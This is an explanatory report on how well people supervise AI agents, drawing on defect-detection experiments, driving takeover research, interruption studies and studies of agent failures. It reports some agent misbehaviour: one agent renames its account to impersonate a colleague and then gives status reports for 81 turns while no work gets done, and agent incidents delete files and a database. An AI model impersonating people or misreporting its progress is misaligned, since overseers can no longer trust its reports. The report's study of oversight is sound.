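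Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it. Finding and repairing a defect itself takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have prevented the failures. Participants went without typing for 43% of the task when they missed the defect and 62% when they resolved it, which fits with stopping to read and think. Measures of gaze, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish successes from failures, so a device that tracks whether someone is looking at the screen would probably have missed most of these lapses.

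The researchers also traced where each attempt broke down:

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect | 10 | 18 |

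Almost every participant checked something, but the most common failure was checking the wrong thing, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed. To find the error, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and know that the total should be zero. In five tasks across the two rounds, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

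A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention, but only briefly. When the silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from only six people, who always saw the silent defect in the last task of a round, so tiredness or the choice of task could account for part of the gap. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%).

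These exercises were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Detection rates ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a different set of defects would change the overall success rate. In real work, too, a supervisor's confidence is probably a very poor guide to how good the check was. In the timing condition, "remaining lapse" assumes that attention eventually returns, but in most of the 43 failures, participants handed over the work without ever recognising the defect.

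### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when the system fails. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisor falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. Because the agent now does the work, the supervisor also loses the skill needed to notice when a shortcut has failed.

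Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, though they have not measured it in a deployed agent. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of human approval. A tired supervisor may approve an explanation because it reads well. If developers count that approval as success, training rewards explanations that are easy to skim, and the next supervisor sees even less to object to.

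*Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence that programming skill helps people supervise agents. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If working with agents erodes programming skill, it should therefore erode supervision too. But the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it did not follow anyone over time. It also found no difference in catching defects between people who often used agents and people who rarely did. The claim that supervising agents destroys the necessary skill rests mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and on what users say about themselves. For instance, one person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were getting rusty.

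A defender of selective checking would reply that people are right to stop examining everything. Anthropic makes a version of this case, holding that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. It estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, though Claude made that classification and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did afterwards. The reasoning behind selective checking is simple:

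value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm prevented

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and a check catches half of all errors. If an error costs $100, each check saves an average of 5 cents, less than the value of a minute of anyone's time. If an error costs $1 million, each check saves $500. Even a check that catches 13.6% of errors, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, would save $136. So it makes sense to ignore most of what an agent does and closely examine the few actions where an error would be expensive.

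It is hard to know which few actions need checking. PocketOS's founder had no idea that a token for managing web domains could delete a database, so he would not have marked its use as risky. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* couldn't use their own confidence as a guide, because it was high either way. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need it, but they doubt that someone who has spent weeks approving routine actions will still be able to judge the rare one that matters. A rational policy of selective checking therefore requires someone to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and a checker who keeps the skill to judge them.

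### Testing the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep supervisors attentive, including planted errors, regular work without AI, shorter shifts and rotation. They did not test these on people who supervise agents, but the experiments above give some idea of which would work.

An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planting errors should help most when a supervisor has stopped expecting them, because it makes them common again. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing their first results and 18 of 35 afterwards, which is encouraging. They did not check more often in the second round, but they better understood what their checks showed. However, everyone received the same feedback, so some of the improvement may have come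 from practice.

If the alertness that follows a failure does fade after one success, planted errors will have to be frequent to keep supervisors attentive. Someone must then track every planted defect and remove those the supervisor misses. Planting errors in permission prompts is easier. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use records of missed errors for workplace surveillance.

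The differences between beginners and advanced programmers suggest that supervisors should regularly do the underlying job themselves. Practice in using agents is not a substitute, since it made no measurable difference to catching defects. But manual work helps only when the supervisor lacks skill. Brown knew how to drive, and more practice would not have made him look up. A habit like his needs to be interrupted, for example by an alert from a system that monitors the driver.

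Supervisors may stay more attentive if they get fewer prompts with more information in each. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can act without asking, cuts the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A user would then answer 8 prompts instead of 50. The planted-command result suggests that this would at best keep users near the 17% detection rate of a fresh tester. To do better, the remaining prompts have to give people something to judge, and most current ones show only a one-line command.

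**Shorter watches and rotation.** Mackworth's results suggest that supervisors should watch for rare events for no more than about half an hour at a time. He also found that a telephone call in the middle of a session restored performance, so even a brief interruption may help. For someone approving an agent's commands, it may be better to measure a shift in prompts than in minutes. But rest can't make supervisors perform better than they do when fresh, and it doesn't reduce complacency, which carries over to the next shift.

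Rotation also has a drawback that the other remedies don't. If supervisors change every half hour, an eight-hour day contains 15 handovers. Each brings in someone who is rested but doesn't know what the AI has been doing, and who has no time to catch up if an error begins just after the change.

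## How long does a person need to regain awareness?

Drivers who have to take over from an automated car usually steer or brake within about three seconds. They can need much longer to work out what the traffic around them is doing, and longer still to drive steadily again. A supervisor's recovery time therefore depends on how much awareness and control they must regain to prevent the harm.

Suppose an automated car on a motorway sounds an alarm because a lorry has broken down ahead. The driver's first reaction is to look up from her phone and grab the wheel. To form an accurate picture of the situation, she has to find the lorry, notice a van coming up in the next lane, and judge how fast the van is approaching. She then has to make a correct decision, such as braking instead of swerving in front of the van. Finally, she has to regain stable control so that the car no longer wanders in its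 lane.

The supervisor of an AI agent reaches similar milestones. Their first reaction might be to press the stop button. They then get an accurate picture by finding out which files the agent has changed, and decide whether to restore a backup or repair the files by hand. They have stable control once they can direct the work again without causing new errors.

Most driving research measures takeover time, the time between the car's request (or the appearance of a hazard) and the driver's first deliberate input. It shows when the driver reacted, but not whether they understood what was happening.

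### Reacting before understanding

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for drivers to brake, steer or press a button after a request or a sudden hazard. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

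Many researchers count a takeover as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way, which a driver can do without understanding the situation.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) summarises a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues that timed several steps of the takeover. On average, drivers looked away from their other task 0.5 seconds after the request to take over and put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but did not scan the mirrors until about 3 seconds. Drivers who got the request 5 seconds before they would have hit a stationary object also braked and steered more abruptly than those who got it 7 seconds before.

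Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British driverless car project, describes a similar result. In an experiment by Merat and Jamson, drivers responded immediately to the signal to take over, but braked less effectively than when driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short takeover time can even be a bad sign, because people react fastest when they are about to crash.

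### Forming an accurate picture

Lu and colleagues tested how quickly people take in a traffic scene without having them drive. They showed 34 people animated clips, each 1 to 20 seconds long, from the viewpoint of a driver in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars nearby. When the screen went black, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than, faster than, or as fast as their own.

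Participants placed cars in the correct lanes about as well after a 3-second clip as after a 20-second one, the longest shown. Their counts of the cars showed no clear improvement beyond about 7 seconds, and their overall placement of the cars showed none beyond about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues attribute this to people having to locate the cars before they can track how each one moves.

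A driver who changes lanes after 7 seconds may therefore know that a car is coming up behind, but not how quickly. *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, which used a similar method, reports that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. That matches the time participants in Lu and colleagues' experiment needed to count the cars, but judging speeds takes longer.

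Real drivers could be slower than these participants, who were probably helped by already looking at the screen, knowing what they had to remember, and not having to drive. They could also be faster, because a driver can avoid a collision without being able to draw a map of all six surrounding cars. Participants were also poor judges of whether they had seen enough, since those who felt short of time did not do reliably worse. Similarly, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost equally confident whether or not they had missed a defect.

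Drivers also have to anticipate dangers that have not yet appeared. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) had drivers in a simulator take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a potential danger involving a pedestrian as accurately as when they had been driving all along.

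### Deciding correctly and regaining control

The decision is harder to time because an experimenter usually sees only whether the driver got past the hazard. In an experiment by Mok and colleagues, also summarised by Lu and colleagues, few drivers got past the hazard safely with 2 seconds of warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds drove considerably more safely. The drivers who failed may have chosen the wrong manoeuvre, or the right one too late to complete it.

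Two earlier reviews tried to derive a minimum warning time from results like these. One considered anything under 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues cite both but decline to recommend a safe warning time because they had only average times.

Sometimes the person never reaches a correct understanding. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after the aircraft's speed readings became unreliable. The pilots promptly took manual control, but the aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, but French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft fell into the sea. The pilots were trained and were paying attention to the problem. A supervisor who has misunderstood the situation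 can take indefinitely long to recover, so a longer warning is not enough on its own.

Even when a driver has chosen correctly, smooth control takes time to return. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied the first minute after a handover in a motorway simulator. Each of the 37 drivers in the analysis drove under two rules, one that switched the automation off after six minutes and one that switched it off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds.

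Under both rules, drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds. The car still held its lane well during that time, probably because it was on the course the automation had set. The drivers then made a burst of corrections, and the car wandered more in its lane. Both the corrections and the wandering settled down after 35 to 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues did not compare these figures with the same people's ordinary driving, so "stable" means only that the measures had stopped changing much. The drivers were not necessarily driving dangerously before then, since someone who is steering a little unevenly can still brake for a lorry.

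The table below shows how far apart the milestones are.

| Milestone | What researchers measured | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | First braking, steering or button press | 2.7 seconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Accurate picture | Number of surrounding cars | About 7 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Accurate picture | Positions of surrounding cars | Up to about 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
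| Accurate picture | Speeds of surrounding cars | 20 seconds or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Correct decision | Getting past a hazard safely | 2 seconds too short for most; 5 or 8 seconds considerably safer | Mok and colleagues, in Lu and colleagues |
| Stable control | Steering corrections and position in lane | 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

These figures come from different experiments, so subtracting one from another would not give the time a driver spends on each step. The experiments also started timing at the request or at the beginning of a clip, whereas recovery time starts when attention returns. This makes little difference if the driver looks up within half a second, as Gold's participants did on average.

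Whether any lapse is safe can depend on which milestone counts as recovery. Suppose an error becomes permanent after 15 seconds and the machine takes 2 seconds to stop, which leaves 13 seconds for the lapse and the recovery. If recovery takes 2.7 seconds, the supervisor can lapse for up to 10.3 seconds. If the supervisor needs 8 seconds to anticipate the danger, the limit falls to 5 seconds. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge speeds, no lapse is safe, because recovery alone takes 7 seconds longer than the time available.

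Recovery time should be measured as the time a supervisor needs to understand just enough to prevent the harm. A driver needs little more than a first reaction to brake in a straight line on an empty road, but has to know the speed of the other cars to move safely into a busy lane. A designer who wants to shorten recovery time can therefore look for a simpler action that would prevent the harm, instead of trying to make people think faster.

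### The slowest responders

Average takeover times are a poor measure of how fast people can respond, because drivers use the time they have. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments. These are the averages they found for the four most common warning times, as Zhang and colleagues report them:

| Warning time | Average takeover time |
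|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before taking over, so a slow response to a non-urgent request does not show that they could not have responded faster. A driver who responds quickly to an urgent request may still not be ready.

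Eriksson and Stanton then ran an experiment without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 people travelled at 70 mph while reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and took over when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

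A warning that is longer than the average response time can still be too short for some supervisors. Suppose nine out of ten supervisors respond in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 20. Their average is 3.8 seconds, but if the system gives 6 seconds of warning, one takeover in ten still comes 14 seconds too late.

Published averages can also leave out the worst outcomes. A driver who does not react before a simulated collision has no takeover time to record, so the average covers only those who did react. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes drivers look faster than they are. It matters most in experiments with short warnings, where the slowest drivers are most likely to be excluded.

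They also note that real accidents may come from extreme cases beyond the 99.999th percentile of takeover times, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Only one takeover in 100,000 is that slow, so even if each of the 4,556 participants had taken over several times, the sample would be far too small to show how long such a driver takes. The averages are still useful for comparing conditions, because conditions that slow drivers down on average also tend to make their times more variable.

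In *Transition to Manual* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton recommend designing for the 5th to 95th percentiles of takeover time, the same range engineers commonly use when fitting equipment to people's bodies. This range works for a planned motorway exit, where the car can keep driving until the person is ready. In an emergency, it would leave one takeover in 20 too late.

### What simulators leave out

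People in a takeover experiment know they will have to take over, and that makes them faster. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, drivers responded about 1 second faster the second time they took over than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the pooled times probably come from participants who had just practised.

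Eriksson and Stanton's participants got a request to take over every 30 to 45 seconds, but on the road these requests can be far apart. Joshua Brown had driven with Autopilot for months before his fatal crash.

Simulators can also make people slower, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Eriksson and colleagues compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public motorways in England. The median takeover time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest takeover took 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds on the road, about five times the road median.

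Factors other than danger probably explain some of that difference. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers also had extra training, experience with other driver assistance systems, and a safety driver in the passenger seat. Like the simulator drivers, they received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so the road test did not remove the effect of expectation.

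Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, and concluded that simulators are a valid tool for this research. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before calculating the correlation, and two sorted lists will almost always correlate strongly. The result shows that both sets have a similar shape, with a few very slow responses, but not that a situation which slows drivers in a simulator will also slow them on the road.

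Professional supervisors can respond much faster than either group. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report that its test drivers took 0.84 seconds to respond to failures of its self-driving prototypes, based on 272 events on public roads. The Uber supervisor in Tempe had the same kind of job, but needed 3 seconds when her car disengaged earlier in the trip. Attentive professionals can achieve Google's figure, but an operator would be unwise to assume that every supervisor will do so on every trip.

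### Returning to an AI agent

Comparable measurements do not yet seem to exist for people who return to supervising an AI agent. The closest are task durations, which do not show how quickly people recover from a lapse. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect.

The driving studies can still help in planning for such a return. Answering an alert within two seconds shows that the alert works, but not that the supervisor has regained awareness. If an agent waits at a checkpoint, the supervisor's reply time is a poor measure of the time they needed, because people take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. Anyone setting a time limit for supervisors should expect a few responses to take several times as long as the median.

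Drivers' takeover times do not apply directly to people who supervise AI from a keyboard, because part of a driver's time is spent moving. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. A supervisor at a keyboard avoids most of that movement, so the first reaction may be faster.

Agent supervisors will often take longer than drivers to understand the situation. A driver mostly needs to know where the other cars are and where they are heading, and can see much of that through the windows. How the cars got there hardly matters. Someone reading an agent's log has to reconstruct what the agent has already done, in what order, and with which permissions. An agent's actions also vary far more from one task to the next than the movements of cars on a motorway do.

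The log may lack some of the information a supervisor needs. At PocketOS, a careful reader could have followed every line of the agent's work without learning what its access token allowed. A remote operator who takes over a car has a similar problem, because the operator sees only what the car transmits.

A supervisor can often stop a software agent and study its work afterwards, whereas a car on a busy motorway still needs steering while its driver works out what is happening. In those cases, the relevant recovery time is only how long the supervisor takes to recognise that something may be wrong and stop the agent.

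At the deletion rate claimed in the Claude Code incident, a supervisor who stopped the agent 3 seconds after looking up would lose about 1,400 more files, while one who first read the log for a minute would lose about 28,000 (both figures exclude the stop delay). Stopping first loses this advantage if the agent is doing something that is dangerous to interrupt, or if its harmful action is already complete. In those cases the supervisor has to understand the situation before choosing what to do, as a driver changing lanes does.

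Researchers could measure these times by adapting Lu and colleagues' method. They could interrupt people at unpredictable moments, show them an agent's log for 10 seconds, 1 minute or 5 minutes, and then hide it. Participants would say what the agent had changed, what it was about to do, and whether they would stop it. Scoring each answer separately would show whether people can make the right decision before they fully understand what the agent is doing. The experiment should include logs in which nothing is wrong, because otherwise a participant could get every decision right by always stopping the agent.

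## Does a longer lapse take longer to recover from?

Suppose an AI agent copies a wrong price into a spreadsheet while its supervisor is on the phone. If the call lasts ten minutes instead of one, the supervisor has nine fewer minutes to correct the price before the invoices go out. The supervisor also has more of the agent's work to catch up on, and the wrong price may have reached forty invoices instead of two.

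A longer lapse uses up more of the recovery window, leaves the supervisor's understanding of the situation more out of date, and gives the error more time to spread. The timing condition already accounts for the lost time, but the other two effects depend on what changes during the lapse. If the task doesn't change in the meantime, resuming it takes barely longer after a minute than after a few seconds, but if an agent keeps working, the supervisor can have more to catch up on and correct the longer it runs.

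### Glances away from the road

Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, analysed recordings of people driving 100 cars in everyday traffic. When drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than 2 seconds in total, their risk of a crash or near crash was at least twice that of normal driving. Brief glances to scan the surroundings lowered the risk.

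*An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* recalculated the risks by comparing drivers before a crash or near crash with the same drivers at other times. Tasks that took one or two glances or button presses multiplied the odds of a crash or near crash by 1.4, and tasks that took more than two multiplied them by 2.3.

These results don't show that glances shorter than 2 seconds are safe. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) found that most of the rear-end crashes it examined involved such glances. This is partly because the 2 seconds can be spread over several glances. The National Academies describe the earlier measure as total glance time, for example 2 seconds or more within a 6-second period. Long glances are also rare. If drivers made 95 short glances for every 5 long ones, and each long glance were four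 times as dangerous, short glances would still cause 95 crashes for every 20 caused by long ones.

Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the car in front began to close, and did not look back until they could no longer avoid the crash. How critical the situation had become by then depended on the combination of how long the glance lasted and how fast the situation changed. The best single predictor of a crash or near crash was the share of time the driver spent looking away between 3 seconds and 1 second beforehand. It was a far better predictor than the length of the longest glance. The timing condition implies this result, since only the part of a lapse that falls inside the recovery window reduces the time left to recover.

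How long drivers look away from the road is also an imperfect measure of a lapse. In the same data, drivers talking on the phone had about a tenth of the usual risk of a rear-end crash or near crash, although they looked away from the road ahead about as often as other drivers. When they looked away, they mostly looked at the mirrors and the sides of the windscreen, so they were probably still following the traffic. The National Academies consider this the best explanation, but call for more analysis and warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of crash.

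Longer glances away from the road would cause more crashes even if every driver recovered equally fast, because they leave less time to respond. This evidence therefore doesn't show that drivers recover more slowly after a longer glance. To find out whether recovery itself slows down, researchers need a task that pauses until the person returns.

### Losing one's place

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven quick decisions, such as whether a character was red or yellow. The letters of the word UNRAVEL gave the order of the decisions. About once every six decisions, the students had to type a short code before continuing.

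Students who typed two letters were interrupted for 2.8 seconds on average, and the share of steps they performed out of order rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. Students who typed four characters were interrupted for 4.4 seconds, and their share rose from 1.8% to 5.8%. The increase affected only the first step after the interruption. Students carried out the step they had chosen as accurately as before, which suggests that they had lost their place in the sequence but could still concentrate.

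Participants gave little outward sign of having lost their place. Their correct answers were as fast as usual after the shorter interruptions and only about 0.3 seconds slower after the longer ones. A supervisor who checks an agent's changes file by file could likewise answer a message, resume at full speed and skip a file. Because the shorter interruptions lasted no longer than one step of the task, Altmann and colleagues doubt that fading memory alone caused the errors. They think that moving attention elsewhere, even briefly, is enough to cause them.

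Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested a wider range of lengths. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer switched them to following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. The researchers measured how long each student took to make the next click after returning to the recorder. In the experiment with the longest interruptions, which had 11 students in the analysis, the average closely followed this curve:

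time to resume = 1.03 + 0.19 × ln(length of interruption)

with both times in seconds. Each doubling of the interruption adds about 0.13 seconds. The table gives the times calculated from the curve, next to the measured share of first clicks that departed from the student's usual sequence.

| Length of interruption | Time to resume | Wrong first click |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.24 seconds | 2% |
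| 8 seconds | 1.43 seconds | 6% |
| 13 seconds | 1.52 seconds | 5% |
| 23 seconds | 1.63 seconds | 9% |
| 38 seconds | 1.72 seconds | 10% |
| 58 seconds | 1.80 seconds | 10% |

When an interruption lasted 58 seconds instead of 3, the students took only about 0.6 seconds longer to make their next click after it ended. If a supervisor recovered in the same way, the extra 55 seconds away would use up about a hundred times as much of the window as the slower recovery. But the share of first clicks that were wrong rose fivefold, and the times in the table cover only correct clicks, so the small delay understates how much the longer interruptions hurt performance.

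Monk and colleagues estimate that the curve begins to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, and they draw no conclusions beyond one minute. In an older experiment by Gillie and Broadbent, neither 30-second nor 2.75-minute interruptions measurably disrupted a computer game. Monk and colleagues suggest that memory had faded about as far as it would by 30 seconds, and that the older experiment's measures were too coarse to detect a delay in resuming.

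In a third experiment, people also returned to their task more slowly after more demanding interruptions, probably because they had less opportunity to keep rehearsing what they had been about to do. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on a colleague's difficult question may therefore forget more of what they were about to do than one who spends 30 seconds waiting for a page to load.

Researchers disagree about how long the disruption lasts. Altmann and colleagues found it only on the first step, whereas Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that it continued after people had resumed. Interruptions may not impair performance on some tasks. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interruptions did not make people's subsequent choices worse overall, which fits the idea that they remembered part of what they had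 already learned.

### Catching up with what changed

The video recorder stayed exactly as the students had left it, and the computer put the mouse pointer back in place. An autonomous system keeps running during a lapse, so a returning supervisor has to learn what has changed as well as remember what they were doing.

For a driver, this extra work probably levels off, because old information soon stops mattering. After looking down for a minute, the driver needs to know about the cars that are nearby now, not those that have turned off. At worst, the driver is like someone seeing the road for the first time, as the participants in Lu and colleagues' experiment were. A driver who has looked away for ten minutes should therefore need about as long to recover as one who has looked away for one minute, provided both are equally alert.

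An agent's supervisor may need the whole history. If the agent has edited 40 files, the last few edits may make no sense without the first. The simplest way to describe this is to let recovery time grow with the lapse:

recovery time = basic recovery time + c × length of lapse

where c is the number of seconds of catching up that each second of absence requires. In the worst case, when the error begins as soon as the supervisor looks away, the tolerable lapse becomes

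tolerable lapse = (recovery window − basic recovery time − stop delay) ÷ (1 + c)

With a window of 60 seconds, a basic recovery time of 10 seconds and a stop delay of 5 seconds, the tolerable lapse is 45 seconds if the supervisor has no catching up to do. It falls to 30 seconds if each second away requires half a second of catching up, and to 15 seconds if each requires two seconds.

The need to catch up means that time away before the error also lengthens recovery. Suppose this supervisor looks away for 60 seconds and the error begins 20 seconds in. With a fixed recovery time, the machine stops 55 seconds after the error began, just in time. But the supervisor has a full minute of activity to catch up on, including the 20 seconds before the error. If each second away requires only a tenth of a second of catching up, recovery takes 16 seconds, and the machine stops 61 seconds after the error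 began, when the harm is already permanent.

Nobody has measured c for people who supervise AI agents, and it probably varies by task. If a supervisor can safely stop the agent before reading its log, most of the catch-up time drops out of the calculation.

### Time automated and time inattentive

A machine can run by itself for much longer than its supervisor is inattentive. In Tempe, the supervisor had last taken control about 19 minutes before the fatal glance, which lasted about 5 seconds. Another supervisor could watch the road throughout an hour of automated driving.

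Experiments can easily confuse the length of a lapse with the time spent under automation. Suppose drivers take over more slowly after an hour of automation than after five minutes. They may be tired from the long watch, or may trust the car so much that they no longer expect a request. They may also have become absorbed in a film, which is a longer lapse. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could have both groups look away for 20 seconds just before the request. If the group that had driven for an hour were still slower, the length of that final look away could not be the reason. To isolate the effect of the lapse, the experimenter could then give every driver an hour of automation and vary how long they look away before the request.

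If long periods of automation mainly make people look away more often or for longer, as months of uneventful driving may have done to Joshua Brown, a system that makes them look back at the road deals with most of the problem. If long periods of automation make people slower even when they are looking, they need a break or a longer warning.

The length of a lapse is probably least useful for predicting recovery time when the driver is drowsy. In the reanalysis of the 100-car recordings, drowsiness raised the odds of a crash or near crash by a factor of 38.7, far more than tasks that took several glances. That figure does not measure recovery time, because it comes from manual driving and combines all the effects of drowsiness, including more frequent lapses. But a driver who has fallen asleep has to wake up before any step of recovery can begin, so recovery time may jump at the moment of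 falling asleep. Ten seconds asleep could then take longer to recover from than a minute spent reading.

### How an agent's early mistake spreads

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the chat account it was using "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with none of the work done and the account still renamed.

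*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to illustrate how an early mistake can shape everything that follows. A supervisor who came back after 20 minutes would have found a long series of plausible status reports, and would have had to scroll back past all of them to find the message that went to the wrong person.

The study traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was about two-thirds of a run. If every step took the same time, the fault in an hour-long run would occur after about 11 minutes and the failure would become visible about 40 minutes later.

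In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the faulty information and used it again, which the study calls contamination. Often, one agent wrote a wrong belief into its plan or notes and passed it to another, which then acted on it. Correcting the last action does not help much, because the belief behind it remains. Agents that noticed they were in a loop usually changed their next action but kept the belief, and ended up in a slightly different loop.

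A returning supervisor could often have found evidence against the error before the failure. The record contained such evidence in 68 runs, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. A supervisor who read only what the agents wrote would have missed it, so relying on their summaries to save time after a long lapse is risky.

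The agents responded in 34 runs, for instance by retrying or changing the plan, and no response fully removed the fault. But the study included only runs that failed, and a run in which an agent completely corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded and been excluded.

The data are also limited because a language model, Anthropic's Claude, traced the faults, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have not yet had people check its work. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs in the larger collection, and Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs in 52 of them. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study shows how a mistake spreads within a task but provides little evidence about lasting damage elsewhere.

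### Taking over work that contains a mistake

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistake becomes harder to repair the longer an agent keeps working after making it. They collected 619 failed runs by six AI agents that operate desktop programs and identified the mistake behind each failure. They recreated the state of the computer at the moment of the mistake and 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps later. From each of these points, an agent resumed one of its own failed runs without being told anything was wrong.

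The table gives results for GPT 5.5, which completed the most tasks, and EvoCUA-32B, the best open-source agent. An agent "noticed" the mistake if it showed it recognised a problem in the earlier work, and "completed" the task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Steps after the mistake | Test cases, all agents | GPT 5.5 noticed | GPT 5.5 completed | EvoCUA-32B noticed | EvoCUA-32B completed |
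|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 24.7% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 443 | 26.7% | 24.3% | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 373 | 32.3% | 20.9% | 30.3% | 4.4% |
| 15 | 328 | 28.6% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 273 | 16.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 231 | 21.0% | 18.9% | 21.8% | 2.3% |

GPT 5.5 did not do steadily worse as the mistake got older. It failed about four times out of five even when it took over immediately, so delay was not its main difficulty. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent recognised a problem, compared with 12.2% when it did not. The difference was small because agents often identified the problem and then left the damage in place.

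Between 20 and 25 steps, success fell for all four agents that had completed any tasks at 20. Hu and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by step 25 the image of the original mistake had gone. They could see that something was wrong but not how it had started. If that explanation is right, recovery gets harder suddenly, when the evidence disappears, rather than gradually.

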